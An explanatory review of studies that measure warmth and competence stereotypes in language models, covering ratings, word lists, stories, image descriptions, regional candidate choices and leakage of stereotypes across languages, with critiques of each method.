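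In the study by Jeoung and colleagues, refusals depended heavily on the group. Bard refused nearly every question about poor Black people, and it has no position for White people or welfare recipients in the comparison with the human map. In contrast, text-davinci-003 refused at most about 5 percent of the questions about any group. When a model refuses mainly for groups with sensitive stereotypes, its map is incomplete and the average that divides high from low ratings shifts. Bard's result of 13 of 15 might have been different if it had rated the two missing groups.

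The high scores that Ostrow and Lopez found are harder to explain. Developers train chat models to be polite, which could raise every rating. Or the models may tend to give numbers above the middle of a scale, whatever the question is. Psychologists check for this tendency by reversing some items. A respondent who gives a group 4 for "friendly" and 4 for "unfriendly" probably has a habit of giving high numbers. This check is difficult to use with the models because they refuse to rate negative traits.

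The shift isn't universal, either. Averaged over the groups they rated, the three models in the study by Jeoung and colleagues scored as follows:

| Rater | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.31 | 3.28 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.42 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Bard | 3.43 | 3.38 |

GPT-3.5 gave lower ratings than people did here, and men and gay men fell in a cluster whose average warmth was 2.88. Ostrow and Lopez later used nearly identical main prompts but found that its averages for the same two groups were between 3 and 4. OpenAI may have changed the model between the studies, and the later study's use of more traits, including "nice" and "kind", may also have contributed. A researcher therefore can't correct a model's ratings by subtracting a fixed amount measured in another study.

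### Larger differences than people report

A model can also exaggerate a stereotype. Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, describes a 2026 paper by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck on gender stereotypes of warmth and competence in ChatGPT's ratings, stories and images. They found larger differences between women and men in ChatGPT's output than in content produced by people.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the groups, so it can't detect this kind of exaggeration. With two groups, the order can only be right or wrong, so the size of the difference is more informative.

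Researchers need a standard to judge whether a difference is too large. For occupations, they can compare a model's output with census figures. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* notes that there is no census of character traits, so it is hard to tell whether a model reflects a stereotype or strengthens it. Researchers can use people's ratings instead, but these depend on who answers and when. A model that matched the views of older Americans might appear to exaggerate when compared with ratings from young people on a survey website.

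Psychologists often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers, but the difference in points on the original scale is a safer way to compare a model with people. Suppose that both rate women 0.4 points warmer than men. If the standard deviation is 0.8 among people and 0.2 between runs of the model, the standardised difference is 0.5 for people and 2.0 for the model. The model's stereotype would seem four times as strong only because its answers were more consistent.

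Lee's finding of larger differences is compatible with the ratings that Ostrow and Lopez collected, in which the models' averages covered a narrower range than people's. A model could compress its ratings when asked openly about stereotypes but exaggerate the differences between groups when it writes a story or draws a picture and the request doesn't mention society's views. Lee describes the exaggeration in ChatGPT's output as a whole, without separate results for ratings, so it could come mainly from the stories and images.

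## Scoring what models write about groups in their own words

With a rating prompt, the researcher chooses in advance which trait the model will judge. Asked how warm nurses are, the model has to give a number for warmth, even if it would rarely mention warmth when describing nurses freely. With an open-ended prompt, the researcher asks for a description and scores the words afterwards.

Having models write in their own words is also closer to how people use chat models, since few users ask for a score from 1 to 5. Many recent models do well on older bias tests, which mostly ask them to recognise a stereotype or complete a given sentence. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) therefore had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories.

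### From a list of words to two scores

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to answer as most people in American society would. They then asked it for 50 single words that most Americans would think describe a given group. They set output randomness to zero, deleted repeated words and warnings about bias, and made plurals singular so the words would match the stereotype dictionary. Asking for single words also avoids most problems with negation.

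The researchers scored representativeness and direction separately. If H of a description's N words are high on a dimension and L are low, its representativeness is (H + L)/N, the share of its words that the dictionary lists under that dimension. Its direction is (H − L)/(H + L), as in the dictionary's original formula.

Nurses and doctors show why both are useful. Americans rate the two groups as similarly warm and competent. But when Nicolas and colleagues let people describe them freely, people mostly used warmth words for nurses and competence words for doctors. Here is how that would look with invented descriptions of 20 words each:

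| Group | Warm / cold words | Competent / incompetent words | Direction (both dimensions) | Representativeness: warmth, competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 8 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 0.6 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Doctors | 4 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 0.6 | 0.25, 0.50 |

Multiplying direction by representativeness gives (H − L)/N, the formula that SADCAT's guide recommends for longer texts. Nurses would look twice as warm as doctors by that formula (0.30 versus 0.15), even though the warmth words are equally favourable to both.

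Nicolas and Caliskan did not score words missing from the dictionary, but Ostrow and Lopez tried to. They asked people and chat models for keywords about their seven groups, and the dictionary's warmth and competence lists contained only 45 percent of the distinct words. For the others, they used an OpenAI embedding model to measure each word's cosine similarity to the average vector of 11 warmth terms and to that of 11 competence terms. They accepted a word if its similarity was above 0.55, the cutoff that gave the best agreement with the dictionary on words it contains.

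This step helps measure representativeness but not direction. All 22 terms are positive, and opposites often have similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. "Unfriendly" could therefore pass the cutoff for warmth as easily as "friendly".

### How closely ChatGPT's words match people's

Nicolas and Caliskan used 1,366 terms for 87 social categories, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for rich people. For comparison, 1,790 Americans each listed four characteristics for three of the terms. The researchers also tested SBERT, a model that turns text into vectors but can't answer questions. They took about 27,000 general words and kept the 50 closest to each term, leaving out near-synonyms. The table shows the correlations with people's answers across terms:

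| Measure | ChatGPT | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, direction | 0.352 | 0.118 |
| Competence, direction | 0.501 | 0.184 |
| Warmth, representativeness | 0.442 | 0.390 |
| Competence, representativeness | 0.503 | 0.217 |

ChatGPT's correlations are moderate, but the human scores are noisy. About 11 people described each term, giving about 44 words per term, and perhaps a third of those concerned warmth. A term's human score for warmth direction would then depend on about 15 words.

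ChatGPT's scores also seem to separate the two dimensions. Its warmth direction correlated at only 0.160 with people's competence direction, and its competence direction at 0.185 with their warmth direction. If its words expressed only a general opinion of each group, these correlations should be about as high as those between matching dimensions. SBERT comes close to that pattern, since its warmth direction correlated at 0.118 with human warmth and 0.096 with human competence.

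SBERT's results may be weaker partly because the words closest to a group's name are often not traits. In a separate test with surnames, only about one to three of SBERT's 50 words concerned competence, which is very few to base a direction on.

Checking direction alone can also miss differences between surnames. ChatGPT's words for Hispanic and White surnames were about equally favourable on competence (0.93 and 0.88), but 43 percent of the words for White surnames concerned competence, compared with 31 percent for Hispanic ones. Among the category terms, engineers and musicians had almost the same competence direction, but ChatGPT used more competence words for engineers. Across all the terms, direction explained only about 5 percent of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6 percent for competence.

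The comparison of women and men is less clear. Nicolas and Caliskan say that ChatGPT used more warmth words for women but described both genders with similar warmth direction. However, the gap in direction was one standard deviation and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the genders may well differ on both measures.

### Predicting approval

Nicolas and Caliskan also asked ChatGPT to rate how positively American society viewed each group, and asked people the same question. They then tested how well the scores from ChatGPT's word lists predicted the ratings. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²):

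| Predictors | ChatGPT's own ratings | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Direction on both dimensions | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| Direction and representativeness | 0.203 | 0.227 |
| The same, plus their interaction | 0.316 | 0.322 |

Representativeness therefore adds information, mostly through its interaction with direction. In the regression for ChatGPT's own ratings, the effect of competence direction is about −0.03 + 0.60 × representativeness. The effect is 0.03 when a tenth of the words concern competence and 0.33 when six tenths do. Being seen as competent thus improves a group's overall rating mainly when competence is a large part of what ChatGPT associates with the group.

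The interaction term is direction times representativeness, which equals the mixed formula, (H − L)/N. Once the regression includes this term, direction alone adds almost nothing to the prediction of ChatGPT's ratings. The mixed formula may therefore be a good choice for predicting approval, though it is a poor one for comparing a model with people's ratings of warmth and competence. Even the fullest regression leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

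### Fourteen kinds of content

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) looked at what else the words were about. They gave the same task to ChatGPT, the chat model Mixtral 8x7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B, which was trained to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. The human figures come from earlier surveys.

The table shows the share of words that concerned each topic, followed by their average direction:

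| Topic | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 18%, 0.25 | 21%, 0.55 | 18%, 0.67 | 17%, 0.23 |
| Assertiveness | 14%, 0.48 | 20%, 0.48 | 17%, 0.52 | 21%, 0.44 |
| Morality | 16%, −0.09 | 17%, 0.30 | 17%, 0.45 | 25%, −0.14 |
| Sociability | 16%, −0.02 | 13%, 0.28 | 12%, 0.45 | 18%, −0.14 |
| Status | 9%, 0.17 | 9%, 0.28 | 9%, 0.31 | 6%, 0.10 |
| Health | 3%, −0.75 | 4%, −0.40 | 4%, −0.50 | 5%, −0.56 |

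The four facets of warmth and competence were the most common topics in all three models. Together they accounted for about 54 percent of the words from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 percent of those from Llama 3. The full set of 14 dimensions, which also includes political and religious beliefs, appearance, emotions and deviance, covered 88 to 94 percent of the words.

The models also raised each topic about as often as people did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 across the dimensions. Some of this similarity may come from the dictionary, because a long list will match many words no matter who wrote them.

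The directions differ more. ChatGPT and Mixtral described groups as more moral, sociable and able than people did, while Llama 3 was close to the human figures. This helps explain the generous ratings that Ostrow and Lopez found. The models weren't picking numbers here, so a habit of picking high ones can't be the cause. Training as a chatbot is more likely, though Llama 3 differs from the other two models in other ways too.

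When prompted with terms for Black people, ChatGPT produced only warnings, so Nicolas and Caliskan had to drop that category from its results. Open-ended prompts therefore don't avoid the problem of refusals.

Asking a model for five words also gives somewhat different results from asking for 50, because the content changes as the list goes on. Sociability accounted for 7.8 percent of ChatGPT's first words and 17.5 percent of its fiftieth words, while ability tended to come up earlier. Surveys usually ask people for ten words or fewer.

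Nicolas and Caliskan's analysis supports the idea that the words cover many topics, but it doesn't show that 14 is the right number. They first grouped 5,871 distinct answers by similarity and used several statistical criteria to choose the number of groups. Six criteria favoured two groups and five favoured 59, close to the maximum tested (60). They chose 59 to preserve variety, then found that most of these groups fitted topics already in their dictionary.

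The researchers also tested whether the 14 dimensions improved predictions of each model's own ratings of the groups. Their baseline used only how positive the words were. Adding the dimensions raised R² from 0.240 to 0.526 for ChatGPT, from 0.275 to 0.426 for Mixtral and from 0.289 to 0.343 for Llama 3. When they used ChatGPT's words to predict people's ratings instead, R² rose from 0.553 to 0.620, a smaller increase than for ChatGPT's own ratings.

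These figures don't show how much the other dimensions add beyond warmth and competence, because the regression included all 14 dimensions at once. Morality, a facet of warmth, had the strongest correlation with ChatGPT's ratings (0.24), compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for status, emotions and beliefs. Those three were still significant with the warmth and competence facets in the regression, so they seem to add something. A fairer test of the SCM would start with warmth and competence and then add the rest.

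### Keywords and stories

The keywords that Ostrow and Lopez collected show which parts of a stereotype chat models repeat. These were the five most frequent answers for three groups:

| Group | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive | fluid, creative, brave, open-minded, diverse |
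| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood | open-minded, fluid, confused, experimental, attractive |
| Heterosexual people | normal, strong, natural, competitive, conservative | traditional, conservative, trustworthy, friendly, honest | traditional, normal, stable, family-oriented, romantic |

The models mostly left out the insults. The main exception is Gemini's "confused" for bisexual people. Unlike the selection task, this one allowed negative words, so their absence is evidence about the models, although it may only mean that developers trained them to be polite.

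The models' keywords for women and men were closer to people's. People and all three models had "nurturing" among their top five words for women, and people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had "confident" among theirs for men. GPT-3.5 followed the human pattern of warmth and competence words quite closely, while Gemini's words for each group leaned heavily towards either warmth or competence.

Ostrow and Lopez then used five prompts to get descriptions and stories about a character from each group, producing 50 texts per group. They extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives and scored them in the same way as the keywords. The groups ranked in roughly the same order on competence as in the survey, but the texts contained more warmth words than competence words for most groups, and the overall match was weaker.

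A word's distinctiveness score is its probability in texts about one group divided by its overall probability. Some high-scoring words were expected, such as "kindness" and "compassion" for women in GPT-3.5's texts. Others included "mountains" for women and "dragon" for men. With 50 texts, a single story about a dragon can have a large effect on the scores.

Reading the stories showed that characters from sexual and gender minorities often suffered for their identity, which the scores had missed. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. A word count doesn't capture that the condemnation comes from the villagers, or that the reader is probably meant to sympathise with their victim.

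In a study Lee describes, Wölfle and Schmuck compare a model's stories and images with content made by people. This comparison is useful because a method that scores stories wrongly should make similar errors on human and machine ones. Because the gender differences were larger in ChatGPT's output, Wölfle and Schmuck worry about its use in storytelling for children. They also argue that correcting a model won't be enough while its training data remain biased.

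Some differences in stories concern plot more than personality. In-Mind cites research in which models linked female protagonists with emotions and community building, and male ones with logic and fighting. A heroine who builds a community could be warm, competent or both, depending on how the story describes her.

### Scoring descriptions of pictures

The same approach can test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated 18,360 pictures of people in 102 occupations, varying gender, race and colour (white, red or blue) while trying to keep everything else the same. They then asked eight models to describe each person objectively and projected the descriptions onto warmth and competence axes.

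In seven of the eight models, pictures of men scored significantly lower on competence than matching pictures of women, and in six they scored higher on warmth. This pattern reverses the usual human stereotype. The differences were highly significant partly because there were about 9,180 pairs of pictures. Dividing the reported t-statistics by the square root of that number gives differences in competence of 0.01 to 0.41 standard deviations.

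The formula may have caused the reversal. Choi and colleagues built each axis from positive words only, without subtracting their opposites, so whatever "friendly" and "capable" have in common remains in both axes. They then used coordinates, which subtract part of one score from the other.

Suppose the axes have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, and that descriptions of women are closer than those of men to both the warmth axis (by 0.03) and the competence axis (by 0.05). The women's warmth coordinate will differ from the men's by (0.03 − 0.8 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.8²), or about −0.03, and their competence coordinate will be about 0.07 higher. Women would then look colder than men despite being described in warmer terms.

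The real overlap may be smaller, but other results are consistent with this explanation. An ordinary sentiment test scored descriptions of women higher in all eight models. In every model, red pictures also scored higher than blue ones on competence and lower on warmth, so the two scores again moved in opposite directions. The words most typical of men included "intellectual" and "distinguished", while those for women included "graceful" and "beauty". Choi and colleagues take these words as support for the competence result, but they seem to support the opposite.

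Choi and colleagues also report that competence was almost uncorrelated with positive language (0.014) and warmth only weakly correlated with it (0.189). They see this as evidence that the SCM scores capture something ordinary sentiment analysis misses. They may be right, but the formula itself would tend to lower these correlations, because subtracting what the two dimensions share also removes some of the general positivity.

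Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) prompted three image generators for a competent or a warm person and counted how many women and men appeared. This method starts from the trait instead of the group and requires no text scoring.

### Whether two dimensions are enough

Models' associations with groups can't be reduced to one scale of good and bad. The evidence includes ChatGPT's separate correlations with human ratings of warmth and competence, and the ratings in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), where six recent models tended to rate regional groups as less competent if they rated them as warmer. Two dimensions are enough to place groups on the same map as the human surveys, because that map uses only warmth and competence.

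Warmth and competence are less adequate for describing what models write. In the taxonomy study, the dictionary matched more than a third of the words to neither dimension. The other 10 dimensions may not all be separate from the first four, though. The shares for ChatGPT add up to about 119 percent, so many words count under more than one dimension, and status is so closely tied to competence in human surveys that it may hardly be a separate dimension.

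Other topics don't fit as easily into warmth and competence. ChatGPT often associated heterosexual people with being normal, and poor people with emotions. Nicolas and Caliskan point out that such content can matter for particular decisions. In research with people, stereotypes about health helped predict which groups participants would prioritise for access to healthcare, and stereotypes about foreignness helped predict which groups they would protect from discrimination in hiring. An audit that measured only warmth and competence could therefore miss important stereotypes in a model used for hiring.

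Researchers can add dimensions without changing the method much. Fraser and colleagues note that their projections would work with any set of axes. Researchers can also test for specific stereotypes, as *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) does with traits such as aggressiveness and gossiping. A gossip may be both sociable and untrustworthy, and the two traits could cancel out in an average warmth score, hiding the stereotype.

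Even words that fit the two dimensions can lose part of their meaning when they are scored. Ostrow and Lopez's method counts "brave" and "resilient" as competence words, so using them to describe a minority group raises its competence score. But people usually call someone resilient because of hardship they have endured, which neither dimension measures.

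## Whether the placement of groups holds across languages

Most comparisons between language models' and people's views of groups' warmth and competence use English prompts and American ratings. People who speak other languages may see groups differently, and a model may answer differently in those languages. Researchers can translate a prompt and check whether a model still rates the same groups similarly on warmth and competence. They can ask about a country's own groups, such as Indian castes or people from different Chinese provinces, and compare the answers with what people there think. They can also check whether stereotypes held by speakers of one language appear in a model's answers in another.

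These checks can conflict. If Japanese and American people disagree about a group, a model that gives the same answer in Japanese and English must misreport the views of at least one population.

### What surveys in other countries found

In *Stereotype content model across cultures* (2009), Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues tested the theory in seven European countries and in Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea. In Europe, 755 volunteers, mostly students, rated the 15 countries that then belonged to the European Union. In the three Asian samples, students first listed the groups in their own society, and other students then rated those groups in their own language.

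Warmth and competence separated the groups in every sample, and every sample had mixed stereotypes, in which a group is rated high on one dimension and low on the other. Perceived status correlated strongly with perceived competence in every sample (0.63 to 0.87). Perceived competition correlated negatively with warmth, but much more weakly (−0.02 to −0.48), and the correlation wasn't significant in France, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom.

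The main difference was that none of the three Asian samples had a cluster of groups high on both warmth and competence. In the American surveys, this cluster contains students and the middle class, groups that respondents belong to or take as a standard. South Korean respondents placed college students in a cluster with middling competence and slightly higher warmth, while Japanese respondents placed students in a cluster that was more competent than warm. Cuddy and colleagues attribute the missing cluster to modesty about one's own groups in collectivist cultures.

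That explanation may not apply to China today. In *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2021) had 1,315 students rate 41 groups in 2018, and the four clusters matched the four quadrants. Soldiers, firefighters, scientists and the students' own group, undergraduates, were all in the admired quadrant. The missing quadrant in the Hong Kong study could reflect the place, the year, the list of groups or the small sample of 60 students.

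Some groups hold similar positions in different countries. In both the United States and mainland China, rich people were seen as competent but cold, and elderly people as warm but incompetent. But Americans in 2002 rated poor people and welfare recipients low on both dimensions, while Chinese students saw them as warm but incompetent, along with farmers and migrant workers. A language model that described welfare recipients as cold in Chinese would match the American ratings rather than the Chinese ones.

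Many groups can't be compared because they matter in only one country. In *Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence in stereotype content*, Durante, Fiske and colleagues (2013) asked people in more than 20 countries to list the groups in their society. Of the 235 groups they collected, 140 came up in only one of the 29 listing studies, and only 19 came up in at least ten. A study that translates the American list into other languages will therefore miss many of the groups that speakers of those languages think about.

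Opinions of other nationalities can differ even more. In *War or Peace?*, American, Chinese and Japanese participants rated one another's nations. Americans gave the Chinese an average warmth rating of 4.23, Chinese participants gave them 5.00 and Japanese participants gave them 2.93. The competence ratings differed less (5.35, 5.58 and 4.40 respectively).

A prompt's language doesn't determine which society's opinion the model should report. Spanish is spoken in both Bolivia and Spain, and a researcher can ask in English what Japanese people think. Naming a society in the prompt avoids some of this ambiguity.

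### Thirty-four Chinese regions in two languages

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (July 2026) is the most direct test of prompt language. The researchers asked three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) for their "default impression" of residents of each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models rated the residents from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition), and the researchers averaged the ratings over five runs.

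With Chinese prompts, the models ranked the regions similarly, with rank correlations between pairs of models averaging 0.76 for warmth and 0.88 for competence. The developers' nationality doesn't seem to explain the disagreements about warmth, since the lowest correlation (0.59) was between two American models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The researchers then repeated the ratings with English prompts. The Chinese and English rankings correlated at 0.75 or more for every model on both dimensions, and above 0.90 for competence in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Translating the prompts therefore changed the order of the regions somewhat, but switching models often changed it at least as much.

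Regions can rank similarly in two languages and still fall in different quadrants, as GLM-5.2's ratings show. Its English ratings were lower than its Chinese ratings by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence, although the rankings still correlated at 0.75 and 0.83. Averaging its trait means gives about 3.60 for warmth and 3.70 for competence in Chinese, which implies English averages of about 3.13 and 2.96. With the dividing line at the midpoint of 3, the average region would be warm and competent in Chinese but warm and slightly incompetent in English. Drawing the line at the model's own average in each language would remove this shift.

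The agreement between languages also doesn't mean that English and Chinese speakers share these stereotypes. Agreement would also be high if the model carried Chinese stereotypes over into English. Few English speakers outside China have an opinion of people from Gansu or Anhui, and much of a model's information about them probably comes from Chinese text or from people writing about China, even when it answers in English.

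The models' competence ratings followed regional economies closely. Across the 31 mainland regions, the average rank correlations were:

| Regional statistic | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.81 | −0.33 |
| Disposable income per person | 0.68 | −0.31 |
| Number of broadband users | 0.61 | −0.21 |

This fits the SCM's claim that people infer competence from status, but the GDP figure is for the whole region, and a populous province can have a large economy without its residents being well off. Income per person is closer to the SCM's notion of status, and it had the weaker correlation. The models may therefore be responding partly to a region's size or prominence.

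### The claim of a human-like pattern

Across the six models, the correlation between warmth and competence ranged from −0.16 to −0.56 and was statistically significant in all but GPT-5.4. The researchers call this a human-like trade-off that resembles the mixed stereotypes of the stereotype content model (SCM).

The study has no human ratings, so it can't show that people see these 34 regions in the same way. The SCM also doesn't require a negative correlation between warmth and competence, since mixed stereotypes can be common without one. If groups are spread evenly over all four quadrants, half of them have mixed stereotypes and the correlation is about zero. Durante and colleagues treat a correlation near zero as the sign of a society with many mixed stereotypes. A strongly negative correlation would mean that the admired and despised quadrants were nearly empty.

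Human ratings of social groups usually show a positive correlation between warmth and competence. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* (Grigoryev, Fiske and Batkhina, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.46 across 60 ethnic groups, and values from −0.19 to 0.92 in other SCM samples. Ji and colleagues cite two earlier Chinese studies with correlations of only 0.12 and 0.18, neither significant. The table shows these results beside the models'. The figures for the American and European surveys come from cluster averages weighted by size, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would across separate groups.

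| Raters | What they rated | Correlation of warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|
| American students, 2002 | 24 social groups | about 0.4 |
| Chinese students, 2018 | 41 social groups | 0.585 |
| Ethnic Russians, 2018 | 60 ethnic groups | 0.46 |
| Students in seven European countries | 15 countries | about −0.98 |
| Six language models, 2026 | 34 Chinese regions | −0.56 to −0.16 |

With 34 regions, a negative correlation has to be about −0.34 or lower to be significant, so the correlations for five of the six models fall below the range that Grigoryev and colleagues report. By that standard, the pattern isn't typical of people.

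But the European result suggests that territories may be a special case. Cuddy and colleagues found that Germany and the United Kingdom scored highest on competence and lowest on warmth, while Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain had the reverse pattern. No country was high on both or low on both. They suggest this happened because every country was an accepted member of the same union, so none was a complete outsider. The same could be true of Chinese provinces. The models' pattern may therefore resemble what Chinese people think, but only people's ratings of the same regions could confirm it.

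Research on Italy gives another reason to collect those ratings. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) asked 245 young Italians how their society sees Southern Italians compared with Northern Italians. On a scale from 1 to 5, Southerners scored 4.45 for sociability but only 2.72 for morality, 2.16 for ability and 2.87 for assertiveness. Averaging sociability and morality would give a warmth score of about 3.6 and hide the gap between them. The Chinese study combines friendliness and trustworthiness in the same way, so its warmth scores could hide a similar gap.

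Caldera and Mosso also asked respondents for descriptions in their own words, then translated these into English and scored them with the stereotype dictionary. The most common answer, at 92 of the 821 words, was "terrone", an insult for Southerners. It has no real English equivalent, and the researchers had to code it by hand, along with other unmatched words such as "mafia". They counted "terrone" as low ability because it is associated with ignorance. Researchers who score a model's descriptions of local groups would have to make similar decisions, and the coding of a single word this frequent can change the result.

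### Choosing between two candidates

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* also tested whether a region's name affects decisions, which few SCM studies of language models do. The models chose between two candidates who were identical except for their region. The nine tasks, three each in education, work and social life, included choosing someone to trust, to cooperate with and to date. Each model compared every pair of regions in both orders, making 9 × 34 × 33 = 10,098 choices. Reversing the order matters because some models favour whichever candidate comes first. A model that always did so would choose every region exactly half the time.

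A region's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another won none. The regions' scores were also similar across models, with average correlations between models of 0.85 for work, 0.74 for social life and 0.60 for education. The education figure is lower mainly because GLM-5.2's scores differed from those of the other models, which had correlations of 0.75 or more with one another.

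These results are worrying for anyone who uses a model to screen applicants, since the region was the only information that could explain the choice. But they don't measure how strong the preference is. The models couldn't declare a tie, so a slight but consistent preference would produce the same scores as a strong one. If a model ranked the regions strictly and always followed its ranking, the scores would run in equal steps from 0 to 1, and their standard deviation would be about 0.30, the highest value possible in this design. The observed standard deviations were 0.21 to 0.30, so the models followed fairly consistent rankings. A higher standard deviation here mostly reflects consistency, although the researchers interpret it as more severe bias. When candidates differ in qualifications, a slight preference for a region might have no effect.

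Richer regions won more often in the social tasks, with an average correlation of 0.72 between income per person and share of wins, even though the same models rated their residents as slightly less warm. If warmth were the main influence on whom a model chose to trust or date, as the SCM might suggest, poorer regions should have had a small advantage. Work decisions fit the ratings better, since they favored regions more as GDP rose (0.76), and competence ratings followed a similar pattern.

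The researchers ran the decision tasks only in Chinese, so the high agreement between prompt languages applies to the ratings alone.

### Stereotypes carried from one language into another

Multilingual models learn from text in many languages, so an association from one language can affect answers in another. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) call this stereotype leakage in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, first posted in December 2023. They tested mBERT (a multilingual version of BERT), mT5 (a multilingual model that generates text) and GPT-3.5 in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi.

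They used the same 16 pairs of ABC traits as in their earlier English study. The communion pairs correspond to warmth, but no set of pairs closely matches competence. The agency pairs are mostly about status, and only "confident" and "competitive" come close to the assertive facet of competence.

To find out what people in each country thought, the researchers ran online surveys in the four languages. Participants chose at least four groups they knew and moved sliders from −50 to 50 to show how American, Russian, Chinese or Indian society viewed each group. Of 286 participants, 151 passed the quality checks. Only 34 of these answered in English, and the researchers required only five ratings per group, so the averages for single groups are rough.

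The 30 groups included ten that the researchers expected people to see similarly in all four countries, such as rich and disabled people, and eight that they expected people to see differently, such as immigrants and Muslims. The other 12 were local, three for each country. The average correlation across countries was 0.60 for the groups expected to be similar, only slightly higher than the 0.50 for those expected to differ. The researchers expected similar views of housewives, but ratings of them correlated at 0.86 between Russia and China and only 0.37 to 0.49 between the United States and the other countries. Over all groups, the correlation between two countries' ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

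The researchers scored associations in mBERT with their sensitivity test and in mT5 with the probability ratio. They told GPT-3.5 that it was writing about a group and had it choose one of two traits as a theme, or neither. They always paired good traits with good ones and bad with bad, so that GPT-3.5 couldn't simply choose the nicer word, and they repeated each choice ten times.

This gave 960 scores for each model and language, one for each of 32 traits and 30 groups. To estimate leakage into Chinese, for example, the researchers fitted this equation:

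Model's score in Chinese = a₁ × American rating + a₂ × Russian rating + a₃ × Chinese rating + a₄ × Indian rating + b × score from a Chinese-only BERT + constant

Cao and colleagues also let the baseline vary by trait. The Chinese-only BERT approximates what a model would learn from Chinese text alone. If a₁ is positive and significant, American stereotypes help predict the model's Chinese answers after accounting for Chinese people's ratings and the Chinese-only model. Cao and colleagues count that as leakage from English.

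Each model had 12 possible routes for leakage, from each of the four languages to the other three. The researchers found leakage on three routes in mBERT, two in mT5 and seven in GPT-3.5. In GPT-3.5, English leaked into all three other languages, and Russian and Indian stereotypes also helped to predict the English answers.

In some of the GPT-3.5 examples, a group would fall in a different place on the map. Chinese respondents viewed immigrants quite favourably, perhaps because many immigrants to China are highly qualified professionals. In Chinese, however, GPT-3.5 associated immigrants with "threatening", "dishonest" and "repellent", in line with Russian and American views. Indian respondents saw feminists as warm, but GPT-3.5 in Hindi associated them more with "cold" and "egoistic". Leakage could also make associations more favourable. Housewives became warmer in English, possibly because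 of Russian and Indian stereotypes, and gay men and lesbians became more "likable" and "confident" in the other three languages.

Leakage is harder to call a fault for groups that people elsewhere don't know, because a model describing them in English has to get its information from somewhere. None of the English-speaking respondents chose to rate soldiers of the VDV, Russia's airborne forces, yet GPT-3.5 described them in English as "confident", "competitive" and "threatening". It is more troubling that GPT-3.5 associated Shudras, a low-ranking group in the caste system, with "powerless" and "dominated" in English and Russian, because readers who have never heard of Shudras have no other impression to compare this one with.

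### Why Hindi was most affected

Across the three models, stereotypes leaked into Hindi from other languages on four routes, more than for any other language. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because Hindi was the only language in the study with relatively little training text. A model with few Hindi examples of how people talk about immigrants may depend on what it has learned in other languages.

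This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. English received leakage on three routes, only one fewer than Hindi. Two of the four effects on Hindi were barely significant (p = 0.048 and 0.047), and with 36 routes tested, one or two results at that level could easily occur by chance. The other two, from Chinese in mT5 and from English in GPT-3.5, were much clearer, at least statistically.

The Hindi-only model may also have been a poor measure of the associations in Hindi text. In mBERT, the coefficient for the single-language model was 0.33 in English, 0.29 in Russian, 0.17 in Chinese and only 0.08 in Hindi. If the Hindi-only model missed common associations, ratings from other countries could help predict them, since people in the four countries partly agree. The equation would then show leakage where there was none. The same problem could affect the finding that GPT-3.5 has the most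 leakage. A single-language BERT is a fairly good guide to mBERT, which has a similar design and training data, but a much worse guide to GPT-3.5. The researchers couldn't check this by retraining GPT-3.5 without one of the languages, and they acknowledge that their results aren't causal.

American stereotypes may also have influenced the respondents themselves. On average, 39 percent of the respondents in Russia, China and India used American social media. If the Chinese ratings already reflected some American stereotypes, the equation would attribute them to Chinese and underestimate leakage from English.

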